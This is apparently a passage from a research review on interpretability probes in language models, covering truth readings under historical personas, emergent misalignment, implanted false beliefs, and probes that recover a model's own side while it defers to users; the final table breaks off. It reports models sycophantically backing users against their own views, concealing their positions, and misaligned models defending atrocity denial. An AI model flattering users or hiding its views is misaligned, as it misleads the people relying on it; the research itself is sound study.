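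Comparing two tasks that differ only in whether they do harm removes some of this ambiguity, so the harmful requests and their harmless rewrites are the closest these experiments come to moral judgment. Even there, a low reading might reflect a trained habit of avoiding certain requests. Researchers could test the connection between preference and moral judgment directly by applying the preference vector to first-person actions like those in the liberal and conservative experiment. They could also apply a morality probe to harmless tasks that the model likes to different degrees, to check whether the probe picks up taste, for example by ranking metaphors above alphabetical sorting.

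## Truth readings during historical role-play

A language model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 will generate the claim that light travels through the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists thought filled all of space. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested whether a truth probe's reading changes when a model generates such claims. Under historical personas, the probe mostly still classified false statements as false, even when the model generated them fluently. Political personas, by contrast, had reversed a morality probe's classifications of contested actions.

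### False statements that Darwin would have believed

Historical figures have an advantage over invented ones. It is hard to say what the wizard Voldemort thinks about most subjects, whereas the science of 1882 is on record and the models reliably know the modern answer. Sturgeon and colleagues could therefore vary separately whether a statement is true and whether the persona would accept it:

| | Darwin would have accepted it | Darwin would have rejected it |
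|---|---|---|
| False today | Light travels through the luminiferous aether. | The Sun orbits the Earth. |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection. | The continents drift. |

The main comparison is within the top row. A probe that tracks truth should give both statements similar scores, while one that tracks the persona's opinion should score the aether statement much higher. The default Assistant and a modern textbook author would reject both statements.

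The 15 main personas were ten real people, including Marie Curie, Thucydides and Richard Nixon, and five types of person, such as an Athenian chronicler. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 statements of each kind for every persona. The main model was Llama 3.3 70B, with Qwen 3 8B as a check.

The researchers produced the personas in four ways. In one, they began the prompt with up to 32 questions and answers about a person's life, without naming the person. In another, they used a system prompt that gave the person's name, period, way of speaking and limits of knowledge. In a third, persona fine-tuning, they retrained the model on in-character answers to 300 questions, such as which smell brings back a memory.

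The most intensive method was character training, which Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues developed in *Open Character Training* (2025) to change a chat model's default persona. It starts from about ten first-person statements describing the desired character. A teacher model answers a set of questions with those statements in its prompt, and the model in training learns to prefer the teacher's answers to its own. The trained model then writes 12,000 transcripts in which it describes itself or talks to a copy of itself, and is trained on those too.

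Llama took on the persona's identity in all its replies under the system prompt, in 98% of them after persona fine-tuning, and in only about half with the 32 biographical examples. So a failure to adopt the role can't explain why the truth readings didn't change under the system prompt or after persona fine-tuning.

### Putting different models on one scale

Raw probe scores are hard to compare across retrained models, because training may shift all the scores or spread them out. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore rescaled them:

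calibrated reading = (s − m_false) / (m_true − m_false)

Here s is the probe's score for a statement, and m_false and m_true are the same model's average scores for known false and known true statements. An average false statement has a reading of 0, and an average true one has a reading of 1. If the two averages were −2 and 3, a statement about the aether that scored −1.5 would have a reading of 0.5/5 = 0.1. The lift is the rise in this reading after training.

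Fine-tuning can also rotate the truth direction. In Llama, the cosine between the original direction and a newly fitted one averaged 0.82 after persona fine-tuning and 0.40 after character training. A probe trained on the original model may then no longer separate true from false well, so the researchers trained a new probe on each retrained model.

The drawback of using a new probe is that a change in the reading can come from the probe as well as from the activations. To check for this, the researchers repeated the measurement with the original probe. For character training, the reading for statements the persona would have believed rose by 0.20 relative to other false statements with the new probe, but by only 0.04 with the original. The rise was 0.39 when they kept the original direction but recalculated the two averages in the retrained model. It was positive with all three methods,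 but its size depended heavily on the method. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so the original probe is enough there, and any change is a prompt-conditioned shift.

### "Are you sure?"

For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues used models with emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on narrow harmful data such as bad medical advice. They also challenged each model after it made a false claim by asking whether it was sure and adding that many experts disagree. The results for Llama were:

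| Training | Lift for false statements | False claims the model defended |
|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% |
| Character training | about +0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% |

When asked whether he was sure about the aether, the fine-tuned Darwin took back his claim while staying in character, replying that he was no physicist and shouldn't have spoken with such certainty. A general tendency to back down doesn't explain this, because the fine-tuned personas defended 65% of the true statements that their era accepted. A misaligned model, by contrast, repeated its claim that Pol Pot's evacuation of the cities had done no harm.

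The lifts in the table are hard to compare because they come from different statements. Those for the first two methods concern errors like the aether, while +0.28 is the average for the two kinds of statement that rose most out of 13, denials of historical atrocities and praise for people who committed them. The average over all 13 kinds, including harmless controls, is only about +0.11, close to the figure for character training. Unequal amounts of training don't explain the differences in lift. With 7,049 training examples each, a model fine-tuned as Ada Lovelace had a lift of +0.17 and a misaligned model had a lift of +0.44.

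The challenge test and the probe also rank the methods differently. Character training made Llama defend false claims about as often as emergent misalignment did, but it raised the probe's readings less than half as much. Misaligned models also often defended false statements about ordinary facts, though the readings for those statements hardly changed. They defended true statements less often (35%), so they weren't refusing to back down on everything. Among the fine-tuned personas, a statement's reading did help predict whether the model would defend it. The rate rose from about 7% for low-scoring statements to 27% for high-scoring ones.

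If a model's "own evaluation" means whatever stays fixed while the personas change, the steady readings are a good candidate, at least for facts. Ying and colleagues had found that truth probes in the same Llama model also work on facts within fiction, such as Frodo carrying the One Ring. The model could similarly have represented the aether as true in Darwin's world, but it mostly didn't. As with the quirky models, though, the steady readings could equally be predictions of what an informed person would say.

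Some prompts do change truth readings. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant specific false facts in the same Llama model, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. They had Claude write 20 system prompts designed to be as convincing as possible and used the best one. The probes then usually classified the false version as true and the true version as false, except for the most absurd claims. Yet the belief was still shallow by the paper's challenge test, a behavioural test in which the model often gave up the claim when another model argued against it. Those prompts argued for a particular fact, whereas Darwin's mostly described who he was.

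### The errors that a persona protects

The personas did have a smaller effect. They lowered the probe's scores for all kinds of statement, true and false, but lowered them less for falsehoods that the persona would have believed. Sturgeon and colleagues call the difference the protection gap:

protection gap = (change for falsehoods the persona believed) − (change for falsehoods it rejected)

At layer 30 of Llama, for example, the system prompt lowered the first group by 0.91 and the second by 1.88, which gives a gap of −0.91 + 1.88 = +0.97. The probes had learned from plain text, however, and at layers 24 to 30 they could not tell true from false in the format of a chat. They worked well at layer 56, so the Llama figures below are from there. They are in raw probe scores, while those for Qwen use the calibrated scale:

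| Method | Gap in Llama | Personas with a positive gap | Gap in Qwen | Personas with a positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 biographical examples | +0.46 | 15 of 15 | +0.03 | 12 of 15 |
| System prompt | +0.86 | 15 of 15 | +0.03 | 9 of 15 |
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.93 | 15 of 15 | +0.09 | 14 of 15 |
| Character training | +0.56 | 14 of 15 | +0.05 | 14 of 15 |

In Llama, the effect is small but very consistent in direction, including under prompting alone. In Qwen, where the scale makes the size easy to judge, the system prompt moved the two groups apart by 3% of the distance between false and true, and only nine personas showed the gap. In both models, the truth readings for falsehoods a persona believed were still much like those for other falsehoods.

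Whether the gap reflects the persona's opinion is less clear. Schouten and colleagues had found that irrelevant context changes truth readings, so Sturgeon and colleagues replaced the biographical examples with other text. In Llama, encyclopedia-style facts produced a gap of +0.33, facts from the other personas' lives +0.67, and the persona's own biography +0.88, so most of the effect didn't depend on using the persona's own biography. These figures come from layer 30, so they deserve less weight. In Qwen, only the persona's own biography produced a positive gap.

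Past errors tend to sound plausible, and a setting in the past might raise the readings for plausible falsehoods whoever the character is. If the readings followed the persona's opinion, they should also have fallen further for truths the persona would have rejected, such as continental drift. They showed no clear sign of this under prompting or persona fine-tuning, but they did fall further under character training. In Llama this extra drop appeared only with the retrained probe, while in Qwen it was weaker but appeared with both the original and the retrained probe. The character-trained Llama did deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the standard model.

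Llama does seem to represent information about the persona's era separately from truth. A separate probe distinguished, with 95% accuracy, falsehoods the persona would have believed from those it would have rejected, and its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction. This resembles the separate directions for a character's belief and an all-knowing observer's. Part of the probe's accuracy may come from wording, since the rejected falsehoods included invented historical events.

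### A changed worldview or another character?

Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that emergent misalignment gives a model a different worldview, while persona fine-tuning points it to a character it already contains. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that misaligned models, too, draw on an existing persona. If so, the larger lift may show that the model has adopted the role more deeply, and the case differs from Darwin only in degree. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions whether the model's representations change in a stable way at all. In its experiments, seemingly minor properties of the training data strongly affected the misbehaviour, and internal measurements did not reliably track when it appeared.

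The truth reading also depends on how the training examples present a claim. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) retrained Qwen3.6-27B on one false claim at a time, using two sets of answers. One set came from a model told to assert the claim and never admit that it was false, and the other came from a model given a coherent account of a world in which the claim was true. Both kinds of training made Qwen state the falsehood. After the first kind, a truth probe could still rank the true claim higher, but after the second it usually ranked the false one higher.

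In that study, the models that kept ranking the true fact higher were the most misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 across facts when the model had learned from the first set. Sturgeon and colleagues found that more misaligned models read false claims as more true. Both results can be true because the first concerns the fact that the training contradicted, while the second concerns claims about history that weren't in the training data. A model could keep ranking the true fact higher and still change its reading of the historical claims.

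Other evidence suggests that fine-tuning on a character's words can change a model more deeply than it did for Darwin. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) trained models on the immediate reactions of someone who believes he is incompetent. A model trained this way became more likely to answer "I don't know" to factual questions it had previously answered correctly, although its training data contained no such questions. In roles not used in training, the overall shift was 44% to 88% as large. The training examples all expressed a single belief, whereas answers about Darwin's memories rarely express his view of the aether.

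None of these tests fully separates believing a claim from playing someone who believes it. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* raises this problem for belief tests in general. It suggests using harmful claims as a slight improvement, because a model might refuse to play a role that requires them. The statements about atrocities are harmful claims, but training on harmful advice may make the model less likely to refuse such roles.

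### Atrocities, torture and broken promises

The role-play experiments provide little direct evidence about moral judgment. The instructions for writing the personas' errors called mainly for mistakes about science, medicine and geography. They allowed social and philosophical assumptions that people have since abandoned, but excluded religious claims and anything still open to debate. Sturgeon and colleagues don't report results for the social assumptions separately, so we don't know whether an Athenian persona changes the reading for a defence of slavery more than for a mistake about the planets.

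The statements for the misaligned models come closer to morality. Kimi K2.6, another language model, wrote most of them in pairs, with the accurate or morally acceptable version labelled true and its opposite labelled false. Reading moral claims with a truth probe isn't as odd as it sounds, since Ying and colleagues had found that factual truth probes carry over to verdicts from ETHICS. These were the lifts for some of the versions labelled false:

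| Statements labelled false | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denials of historical atrocities | +0.29 | +0.41 | +0.16 |
| Praise for people who committed atrocities | +0.27 | +0.25 | +0.13 |
| Approval of betrayal | +0.13 | +0.07 | −0.07 |
| Approval of crime | +0.07 | +0.21 | +0.07 |
| Approval of plainly wrong acts, such as torturing animals | +0.05 | +0.18 | +0.06 |
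| Approval of violence | +0.03 | +0.16 | +0.09 |

The top row concerns whether the Holocaust happened, which is a question of fact, though a morally charged one. The second row mixes fact with evaluation. In one statement, Mao is a brilliant visionary whose campaigns made China prosperous without significant harm, so the statement's reading could rise because of the praise, the false history or both.

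The other rows are closer to pure moral verdicts, and their readings moved much less in Llama. After the training, one probe's truth reading rose noticeably for Holocaust denial but hardly changed for the claim that torturing animals is acceptable. In Qwen 2.5, the readings for crime, violence and plainly wrong acts rose by about 0.2, so the contrast may be specific to certain models.

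## Reading the model's own side while it follows the user

Nothing settles whether a government should cancel student debt the way physics settles whether light travels through an aether. For questions like the one about debt, Pradhan and colleagues judged the probe against the model's own answer. They recorded which side a model took when it had to choose, then tested whether a probe could recover that side while the model was helping a user who leaned the other way. The probe could, which is the best evidence so far that a probe can read something that belongs to the model and not to the user.

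### One question, four framings

Pradhan and colleagues wrote or adapted 220 contested questions. There are 50 each on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions (is it acceptable to ask a friend how much rent they pay?), and choices in software engineering. The other 20 ask how far people should rely on AI. Each question has two opposing one-sentence answers of similar length and tone. The dilemmas come from *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), which put both clear and ambiguous scenarios to language models. The researchers used only ambiguous ones, such as whether to report systematic fraud despite a confidentiality agreement.

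They tested three closed models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5) and three with downloadable weights (Ministral 14B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen3.8-27B). They could read and change activations only in the second group.

To determine a model's position, the researchers gave it the question with both answers and asked which side it would take if it had to pick one. They asked six times per question, varying the order of the answers. They dropped the 13 of 1,320 combinations of model and question in which the six choices split evenly.

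They then put the same question in three other ways, each in a fresh conversation. In the assigned argument, the user asks for the strongest case for one of the answers. In the hypothetical framing, the user says that somebody has asked them the question, mentions which answer they lean towards, and asks for help thinking it through. In the advice framing, the user faces the decision themselves. For example, the question about standing up as soon as a plane lands comes from someone whose plane has just landed. Every model received each version three times for each of the two answers.

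### Own influence and ask influence

Two other language models scored each reply from −4 to +4, depending on which answer it backed and how strongly. The researchers then set the signs so that a positive score always means support for the side the model had picked. Let s₁ be the score when the user favours the model's side, and s₂ the score when the user favours the other side:

own influence = (s₁ + s₂) / 2

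ask influence = (s₁ − s₂) / 2

When forced to choose, Claude Sonnet 5 said it was acceptable to ask a friend about rent. Its reply scored +1.5 when the user leaned the same way and +2.0 when the user leaned the other way, so both users got a moderate case for the model's side. Own influence is (1.5 + 2.0)/2 = 1.75, and ask influence is (1.5 − 2.0)/2 = −0.25. A model that fully backed whatever the user said would score +4 and −4, for an own influence of 0 and an ask influence of 4.

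In assigned arguments, ask influence averaged 3.87 and own influence was close to zero, so all six models can argue for a side they didn't pick. In the hypothetical framing every model moved towards its own side. In the advice framing, ask influence fell by a further half point on average, while own influence stayed about the same. The models pushed their own side least on public policy, but even there they behaved very differently from one another. These are the policy results for the hypothetical framing:

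| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Strength of forced choice (out of 4) | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3.37 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 2.84 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 2.69 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 2.76 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 1.96 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 3.03 | 88% |

Ministral follows the user most closely. Adding and subtracting its two figures gives average scores of +3.34 when the user shares its side and −2.74 when the user doesn't, so it strongly backs the user either way. Pradhan and colleagues call this almost perfect. Ministral backs a user it disagrees with a little less, and the 95% interval for its own side's influence (0.14 to 0.45) excludes zero, so its side still has a small effect on the reply.

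On moral dilemmas, every model pushed its own side more than four times as hard as on policy. Across all the hypothetical questions, replies criticised only the user's position 46% of the time when the user disagreed with the model, and 16% of the time when they agreed. In 85% of these one-sided replies, the model didn't mention having a view of its own.

### When there is little to read

Muse and Sonnet have almost identical results in the influence columns, and both decline to give a verdict on policy in nearly nine replies out of ten. But when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%. So Muse has positions that it leaves out of its replies (it stated a view as its own in none of 282), while Sonnet has few to leave out. If a probe failed to recover Sonnet's side on student debt, that wouldn't show that the model was hiding its view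 or that the probe was bad.

A forced choice produces a side whether or not the model has a preference, which is its main weakness as a label. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models two further options, "equal preference" and "depends". When asked directly for their preferences, the models chose one of these two options between 48% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. Many of the sides models pick in a forced choice may therefore reflect weak preferences or none. This could be especially common in moral dilemmas, since *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) found that most models were highly uncertain about its ambiguous scenarios.

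Pradhan and colleagues' version is better than a choice between two letters, because the model explains its answer and the judges score how firmly it takes a side. Ministral's average of 2.84 out of 4 on policy suggests fairly definite positions. But the probe's labels record only the side, so a reluctant pick counts as much as a firm one. One could train the probe only on firm positions and then check whether its score also tracks how firm a position is, which would show whether it detects more than the side the model takes.

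### What the probe recovers

Each label records whether the side the model picked in a forced choice matches the answer named in the request. For example, Qwen picked REST over GraphQL (two ways for programs to exchange data), so a request from a user who leans towards REST is labelled "agree", and one from a user who leans towards GraphQL is labelled "disagree". Because each question appears with both answers, the topic alone can't predict the label. The researchers fitted a logistic regression at every layer and tested it only on questions it hadn't been trained on.

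On public policy, the probe identified Ministral's side with an accuracy of 0.88, against a baseline of 0.53. With only 50 questions, the true accuracy could easily be several points higher or lower, but it is far better than guessing.

The user wrote the text here and takes each side equally often, so a probe that read only the user's opinion would do no better than chance. The result also helps with a problem in the political-persona experiment, where the personas always said what they thought and the morality probes might have been detecting the coming reply. Ministral's policy replies nearly always support the user, so the coming reply reveals little about the model's side. The assigned arguments reveal even less, yet probes still recovered the model's side there in all three open-weight models.

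The researchers read the activations at the last token of the answer named in the request and at the token where the reply begins, so the model's own side is present before the model starts to argue. It is unknown whether that side is still readable halfway through a first-person argument for the other side. The emotion readings in Claude changed with the current speaker, which is a reason not to assume that it is.

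The moral dilemmas gave similar results, with about 100 prompts per framing. Probes recovered the model's side in every framing for all three models, though least clearly for Muse. In the hypothetical and advice framings, this is weaker evidence than the policy result. The models argue for their own side on moral questions in those framings, so a probe could be detecting the upcoming argument, which isn't a problem when the model is assigned a side to argue.

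A probe trained on one framing also worked on the other two, even though "help me think this through" and "argue for this" call for very different replies. The directions from different framings were closely aligned at the layers where the researchers read them. When the researchers trained a probe on four of the five subject areas and tested it on the fifth, it also recovered the model's side, although directions fitted to different areas did not align. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that the judgment is shared across areas even though no single direction carries it in all of them. That is possible, since Ying and colleagues found that an ordinary comparison of directions can exaggerate how differently two probes sort the same items. But the same pattern could appear if probes rely on different cues in different areas and training on four areas at once picks up several of those cues.

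The figure of 0.88 is also a favourable case. In a later experiment, the researchers used probes to decide which conversations to steer. Ministral's probe caught 77% of the conversations in which the model disagreed with the user and wrongly flagged 26% of the others. Qwen's caught 70% and wrongly flagged 19%. Muse's caught 51% and wrongly flagged 34%, which is only modestly better than chance. All these rates come from data used to fit the probes, so they probably overstate how well the probes would do on new conversations.

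Experiments with factual claims support the idea that a model keeps its own answer separate from its deference to a user. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared cases where a model echoed a user's correct claim with cases where it echoed a wrong one, using only questions the model had answered correctly when asked neutrally. The directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost the same in the early layers, with a cosine of about 0.99, but by layer 25 the cosine had fallen to about 0.07. Steering could also change one kind of agreement without much affecting the other. However, the claims were about arithmetic and simple facts, so the signal that distinguishes the two kinds could represent the truth rather than the model's opinion.

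### Steering towards the other side

To test whether the model uses this information, Pradhan and colleagues took the difference between the average activations for "agree" and "disagree" requests, then used it to steer the model away from its own side throughout the prompt and the reply. In the hypothetical framing, this moved Qwen's average support for its own side from +1.29 to −1.76. Ministral's replies also reversed, while Muse's barely moved on the moral questions. When they steered only conversations where the user disagreed with the model, replies to moral questions followed the user more. Steering equally strongly in a random direction didn't have this effect.

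The full-strength pushes were three times as large as the natural gap between "agree" and "disagree", and they garbled about half of Ministral's replies. The half-strength push, at 1.5 times the gap, is better evidence because it moved the replies the same way and left 96% of them readable. Deleting the direction changed nothing, much as removing the preference vector had left nearly all of Gemma's choices intact. This means the models don't depend on the direction, even though pushing along it can control their replies.

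In assigned arguments, the same push left the models arguing for the requested side at nearly full strength. Pradhan and colleagues infer that the model computes its agreement in every framing but uses it only in some. They steered only requests to argue against the model's own side, and they pushed towards agreement with the requested side. This half of the result is less informative than it looks, because the arguments already scored close to the maximum and had almost no room to get stronger. The only noticeable change was in Qwen, where own influence rose from 0.03 to 0.50, which corresponds to arguments about one point weaker for the side it had rejected. A better test would push towards disagreement while the model argues for its own side. If those arguments stayed strong, the claim that the model doesn't use its agreement in assigned arguments would be much more convincing.

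The direction may also represent agreement in general. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) tried to stop Llama-3-8B-Instruct from agreeing with everything by steering it with the difference between its activations when it agreed and when it disagreed with a user. The steering cut agreement by 89% on topics where the model had agreed with two opposite opinions, but it also cut agreement with correct facts, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. If the direction represents general agreement, steering towards it would make Ministral and Qwen side with users they had opposed, as both did, without changing how either model evaluates the issue.

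Buchan sorted the activations by what the model replied, while Pradhan and colleagues sorted them by the model's earlier forced choice. In Ministral's policy conversations, the reply can differ from the forced choice because the model backs the user whichever side it picked. On moral questions the two mostly match, so a general agreement signal is a more serious alternative explanation there. One could test for it by steering along the moral direction while the model answers users who state plain facts. If steering made the model less likely to confirm that the Earth is round, the direction would at least partly represent agreement.

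The evidence is incomplete by the standard Gilg and colleagues set for an evaluative representation. The probe predicts the model's side well, and steering changes the replies in two of three models. But each model's position on each question stays fixed in the advice experiment, so the experiment doesn't test whether the probe's reading changes when the model evaluates the same question differently. The researchers could change a model's position with a prompt saying, for instance, that it has come to distrust student debt relief, then repeat the forced choice and check whether the probe's reading changes with the position.

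### The model's side or the majority's

Although the labels come from the model, the probe may not be reading the model's judgment. If the model usually picks the side most people would pick, a probe that had learned the majority's view would also do well. For example, if Ministral's answers matched the majority's on 44 of the 50 policy questions, a probe that tracked only the majority's view would score 0.88.

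The probes did better than chance both when the model had picked the first answer on the researchers' list and when it had picked the second, so they weren't just detecting a difference in wording between the two sets of answers. On policy questions, they could still have learned political slant. Kozlowski and colleagues found that Llama tended to endorse liberal positions when it had no persona, and if Ministral does the same, a probe that detected liberal answers would predict many of its picks. Slant is a poor explanation for the results in other areas, though, because choices like REST or GraphQL aren't political. The probes could also have learned which answer most people would recommend. That explanation fits student debt, lost tempers and software alike, so the transfer between areas doesn't count against it.

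In the moral dilemmas, the model's own side probably often matches the majority's. In one, an executive can secretly look at a competitor's confidential plans before a big investment. Claude Sonnet 5 picks the side against using the information, and most people surely would too.

Existing comparisons between models and people don't show how large the overlap is. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 1,618 dilemmas from Reddit to compare the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable with the share of a model's repeated answers that did. The two shares were close when people agreed with one another. On the most divisive dilemmas, they differed by about 0.34 on average for GPT models, which often gave the same verdict nearly every time. A gap this large can arise even if the model always sides with the majority. If 60% of people say "acceptable" and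 a model says it every time, the difference is 0.40.

A survey of people on the same 220 questions would therefore supply the missing information. Researchers could then measure the probe's accuracy on only the questions where a clear majority, say 70%, disagrees with the model. High accuracy there would show that the probe reads the model's side. If the probe were wrong on most of them, it would be reading public opinion, which happened to match the model's choices elsewhere. Fifty policy questions are unlikely to include enough such cases, so the researchers would have to write more, perhaps by taking items from polls and keeping those where the model's answer is the minority view.

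### The missing personas

Even a probe that passed this test might recover only the default Assistant's judgment. Every prompt in the experiment told the model that it was a helpful assistant, so its forced-choice position is its "own evaluation" in the first of the three working senses, the default Assistant's choice. The experiment did not test whether the model would keep that position if it were given a different character. There is reason to doubt that it would, because the 14-billion-parameter Ministral was also one of the eight models in which Kozlowski and colleagues compared liberal and conservative personas.

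Pradhan and colleagues raise the related possibility that the probe partly follows a general Assistant direction. *The Assistant Axis* defines this direction as a model's average activations as the default Assistant minus its average activations in other roles. Roles such as teacher and interpreter lie near the Assistant's end, while poet and zealot lie far from it. An opinion that the Assistant would reject might move the activations slightly towards the far end, and a probe could detect that movement without reading any verdict. This seems unlikely for software questions, where both answers are about equally like an assistant's, but plausible for a dilemma about stealing a competitor's plans.

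Adding two personas, a poet who shares the Assistant's opinions and a teacher who rejects them, would help to separate these explanations. A probe that detects closeness to the Assistant should respond mainly to the persona's role, while one that detects agreement should respond to whether the user's opinion matches the persona's.

To separate the Assistant, the persona and the majority of people, researchers would need questions on which each of them stands alone. They would repeat the forced choice under the persona, take the majority from a survey, and leave the probe as it was:

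| Who stands alone | Assistant's side | Persona's side | Majority's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Assistant | for | against | against |
| The persona | for | against | for |
| The majority | for | for | against |

A probe that always reads the Assistant's side would give "for" on all three kinds of question. One that reads the persona's side would give "against" on the first two, and one that reads the majority's side would give "against" on the first and third. If the probe still read the Assistant's side while a conservative persona sincerely argued the opposite, its output would be the first moral or political reading of this kind to stay the same under a persona that disagrees.

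## Why the experiments differ and what they say about a model's values

Some probes' readings reversed when the persona changed, while others hardly moved. The main experiments differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell which difference matters:

| Study and probe | Source of the labels | Items | What changed | Token read | What the reading followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kozlowski and colleagues, morality | GPT-5-mini | Everyday actions and contested political ones | One-sentence system prompt | Last token before the reply | The persona on contested actions (on everyday ones the judges agree) |
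| Lampinen and colleagues, ethics | Answer key drafted by a language model | Settled | Opposite-day game | The answer, "Yes" or "No" | The answer the game called for, which is no judge's view |
| Lampinen and colleagues, corrected truth | Answer key drafted by a language model | General facts and the conversation's topic | Long conversations | The answer, "Yes" or "No" | The answer key on general facts, the persona on the topic |
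| Gilg and colleagues, preference | The model's own choices between tasks | Harmful and harmless requests | A paragraph describing a character | End of the user's message or of an inserted reply | Partly the persona, partly the Assistant |
| Sturgeon and colleagues, truth | Plain true and false statements | Settled facts, including a persona's errors | System prompt, biography or retraining | End of a statement in the user's turn | Mostly the facts |
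| Pradhan and colleagues, agreement | The model's own forced choices | Contested | The user's opinion and the kind of request | End of the named answer and start of the reply | The Assistant's side, or possibly the majority's |

Three of the results conflict. One sentence reversed a morality probe's output on gun ownership, and a conversation about chakras reversed a truth probe's output, yet a detailed description of Darwin barely changed a truth probe's output on the aether. The last row doesn't conflict with these results, because nobody changed the persona in that experiment.

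### Why some readings reverse and others hold

The morality experiment doesn't settle whether personas change readings only on contested items. The probes that reversed on political actions stayed about 99% accurate on everyday ones, but liberals, conservatives and the default Assistant all agree about the everyday actions, so a probe that always followed the persona would have stayed accurate too. A better test would apply the morality probe to the everyday actions while the model plays Damien Kross, a cruel persona who might reject the usual judgments. The probe should stay near 99% if only contested items can move, but should start rating lies as acceptable if the persona's disagreement is what matters. Gemma's preference readings reversed under Kross on harmful requests, which few people would defend, and this is some evidence against the contested-items explanation.

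The experiments might instead differ because they read the model's activations at different positions. Sturgeon and colleagues read them at the end of a statement in the user's turn, while the morality probes were applied to the last token before the persona replies. In Claude, the emotion directions tracked the emotions of whoever was speaking, so a persona's verdict might be readable only where the persona is speaking or about to speak. The preference results fit this explanation, because in Gemma the gap between harmful and harmless items only shrank at the end of the user's message but reversed at the end of the inserted reply. However, Sturgeon and colleagues also scored their statements in the model's own turn and found no significant change.

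To test properly whether position explains the conflict, one could place the same factual and moral statements in the user's turn, in the model's turn and just before a reply, and train a separate probe for each position. The persona and the Assistant should disagree about every statement. If position is the explanation, the factual and moral readings should both stay the same in the user's turn and reverse before the reply.

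Truth probes, like moral probes, can evidently follow a persona on subjects like election integrity, even though a model needs the facts to predict text whoever is speaking. In the truth half of their study, Kozlowski and colleagues used a linear probe to estimate the probability that claims liberals should endorse were true. The median was 86% with no persona, 98% with a liberal persona, and well below 50% with a conservative one. The conservative persona also brought the median well below 50% for the other two kinds of probe.

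A persona might still shift a probe's moral readings more easily than its truth readings. An ancient Athenian persona would allow a fair comparison, because he would accept both that the Sun orbits the Earth and that a household may own slaves, while modern readers and the default Assistant reject both claims. If, with both probes on a calibrated scale, the persona changed the moral reading for slavery but not the truth reading for the Sun, the difference between morality and truth would matter even when the answers are settled today and the persona disagrees with them.

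A probe's reading may follow the persona when many people in the training text sincerely hold the persona's view today. This guess fits most of the table. Conservatives, believers in chakras and people who think AI systems are conscious all write a great deal, while hardly anyone now defends the aether, and most text that mentions it treats it as a mistake. Lampinen and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which a truth direction emerged because true statements tend to appear near other true statements. If a claim often appears among statements its writers believe, the model might come to represent it in a similar way. Kross fits the guess less well, though his reversal was also the weakest. To test the guess, a model could play an astrologer and then a believer in phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. If the guess is right, the astrologer's errors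 should move further towards "true" than the phlogiston believer's.

How far the model has drifted from its default persona could also matter. *The Assistant Axis* found that coding and how-to questions kept models close to the Assistant, while emotional disclosures and pressure to reflect on their own workings moved them away. The conversation about consciousness that reversed Gemma's readings was of the second kind. The paper also describes a method called activation capping that could test the connection. It leaves activations alone while they stay within a normal range along the axis, and moves them back to the edge of that range when they leave it. For drift away from the Assistant, this amounts to:

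x′ = x + max(0, τ − a·x) a

Here a is the Assistant direction, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest normal value. A researcher could replay the consciousness and chakras conversations with capping. If the truth readings no longer reversed, drift would probably be part of the cause. If they still reversed, that would mean a model can change its answer about chakras without moving far from the Assistant. The researcher would first have to check that the probe's direction w is nearly at right angles to a, because otherwise capping would itself change the score.

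### A procedure for identifying the judge

These tests would explain the general pattern, but someone using a particular probe also needs to know whose judgment it recovers. That requires verdicts from all four judges on the same items. For the annotators, one could ask 20 people about each item and keep the items on which at least 70% agree. For the Assistant, one could repeat a forced choice in fresh conversations, with the answers in both orders and a "depends" option to catch weak preferences. The persona would answer the same questions under its prompt. For the author, a separate group of readers would say what he seems to think of his own action.

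The default condition is worth checking, because a model told that it is a helpful assistant may differ from one given no such instruction. When Gilg and colleagues told Gemma that it was a helpful assistant, its preferences between tasks correlated at 0.975 with those it had shown without the instruction. But a similar prompt in Llama strengthened the link between "liberal" and "good".

The researcher then looks for items on which one judge disagrees with the other three. Suppose she finds 100 of these, 25 for each judge, and makes sure that the lone judge says "wrong" about half the time. A probe that follows one judge perfectly will agree with that judge on all 100 items and with each of the others on 50. A probe that calls everything wrong will agree with each judge on about 50.

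For real probes, let n be the number of items, out of a judge's 25, on which the probe sides with that lone judge. Let N be the sum of these numbers over all four judges. On every other judge's items, siding with the majority means agreeing with this judge, so:

agreement with a judge = n + [75 − (N − n)] = 75 + 2n − N

Now suppose that she tests two probes, both trained without a persona. The choices probe learned from the model's own forced choices, and the ratings probe learned from annotators' labels. The persona is the stern headmaster. These are invented results, with n in brackets after each agreement score:

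| Judge | Choices probe, headmaster prompt | Choices probe, no persona | Ratings probe, headmaster prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 51 (3) | 53 (4) | 67 (12) |
| Default Assistant | 53 (4) | 85 (20) | 69 (13) |
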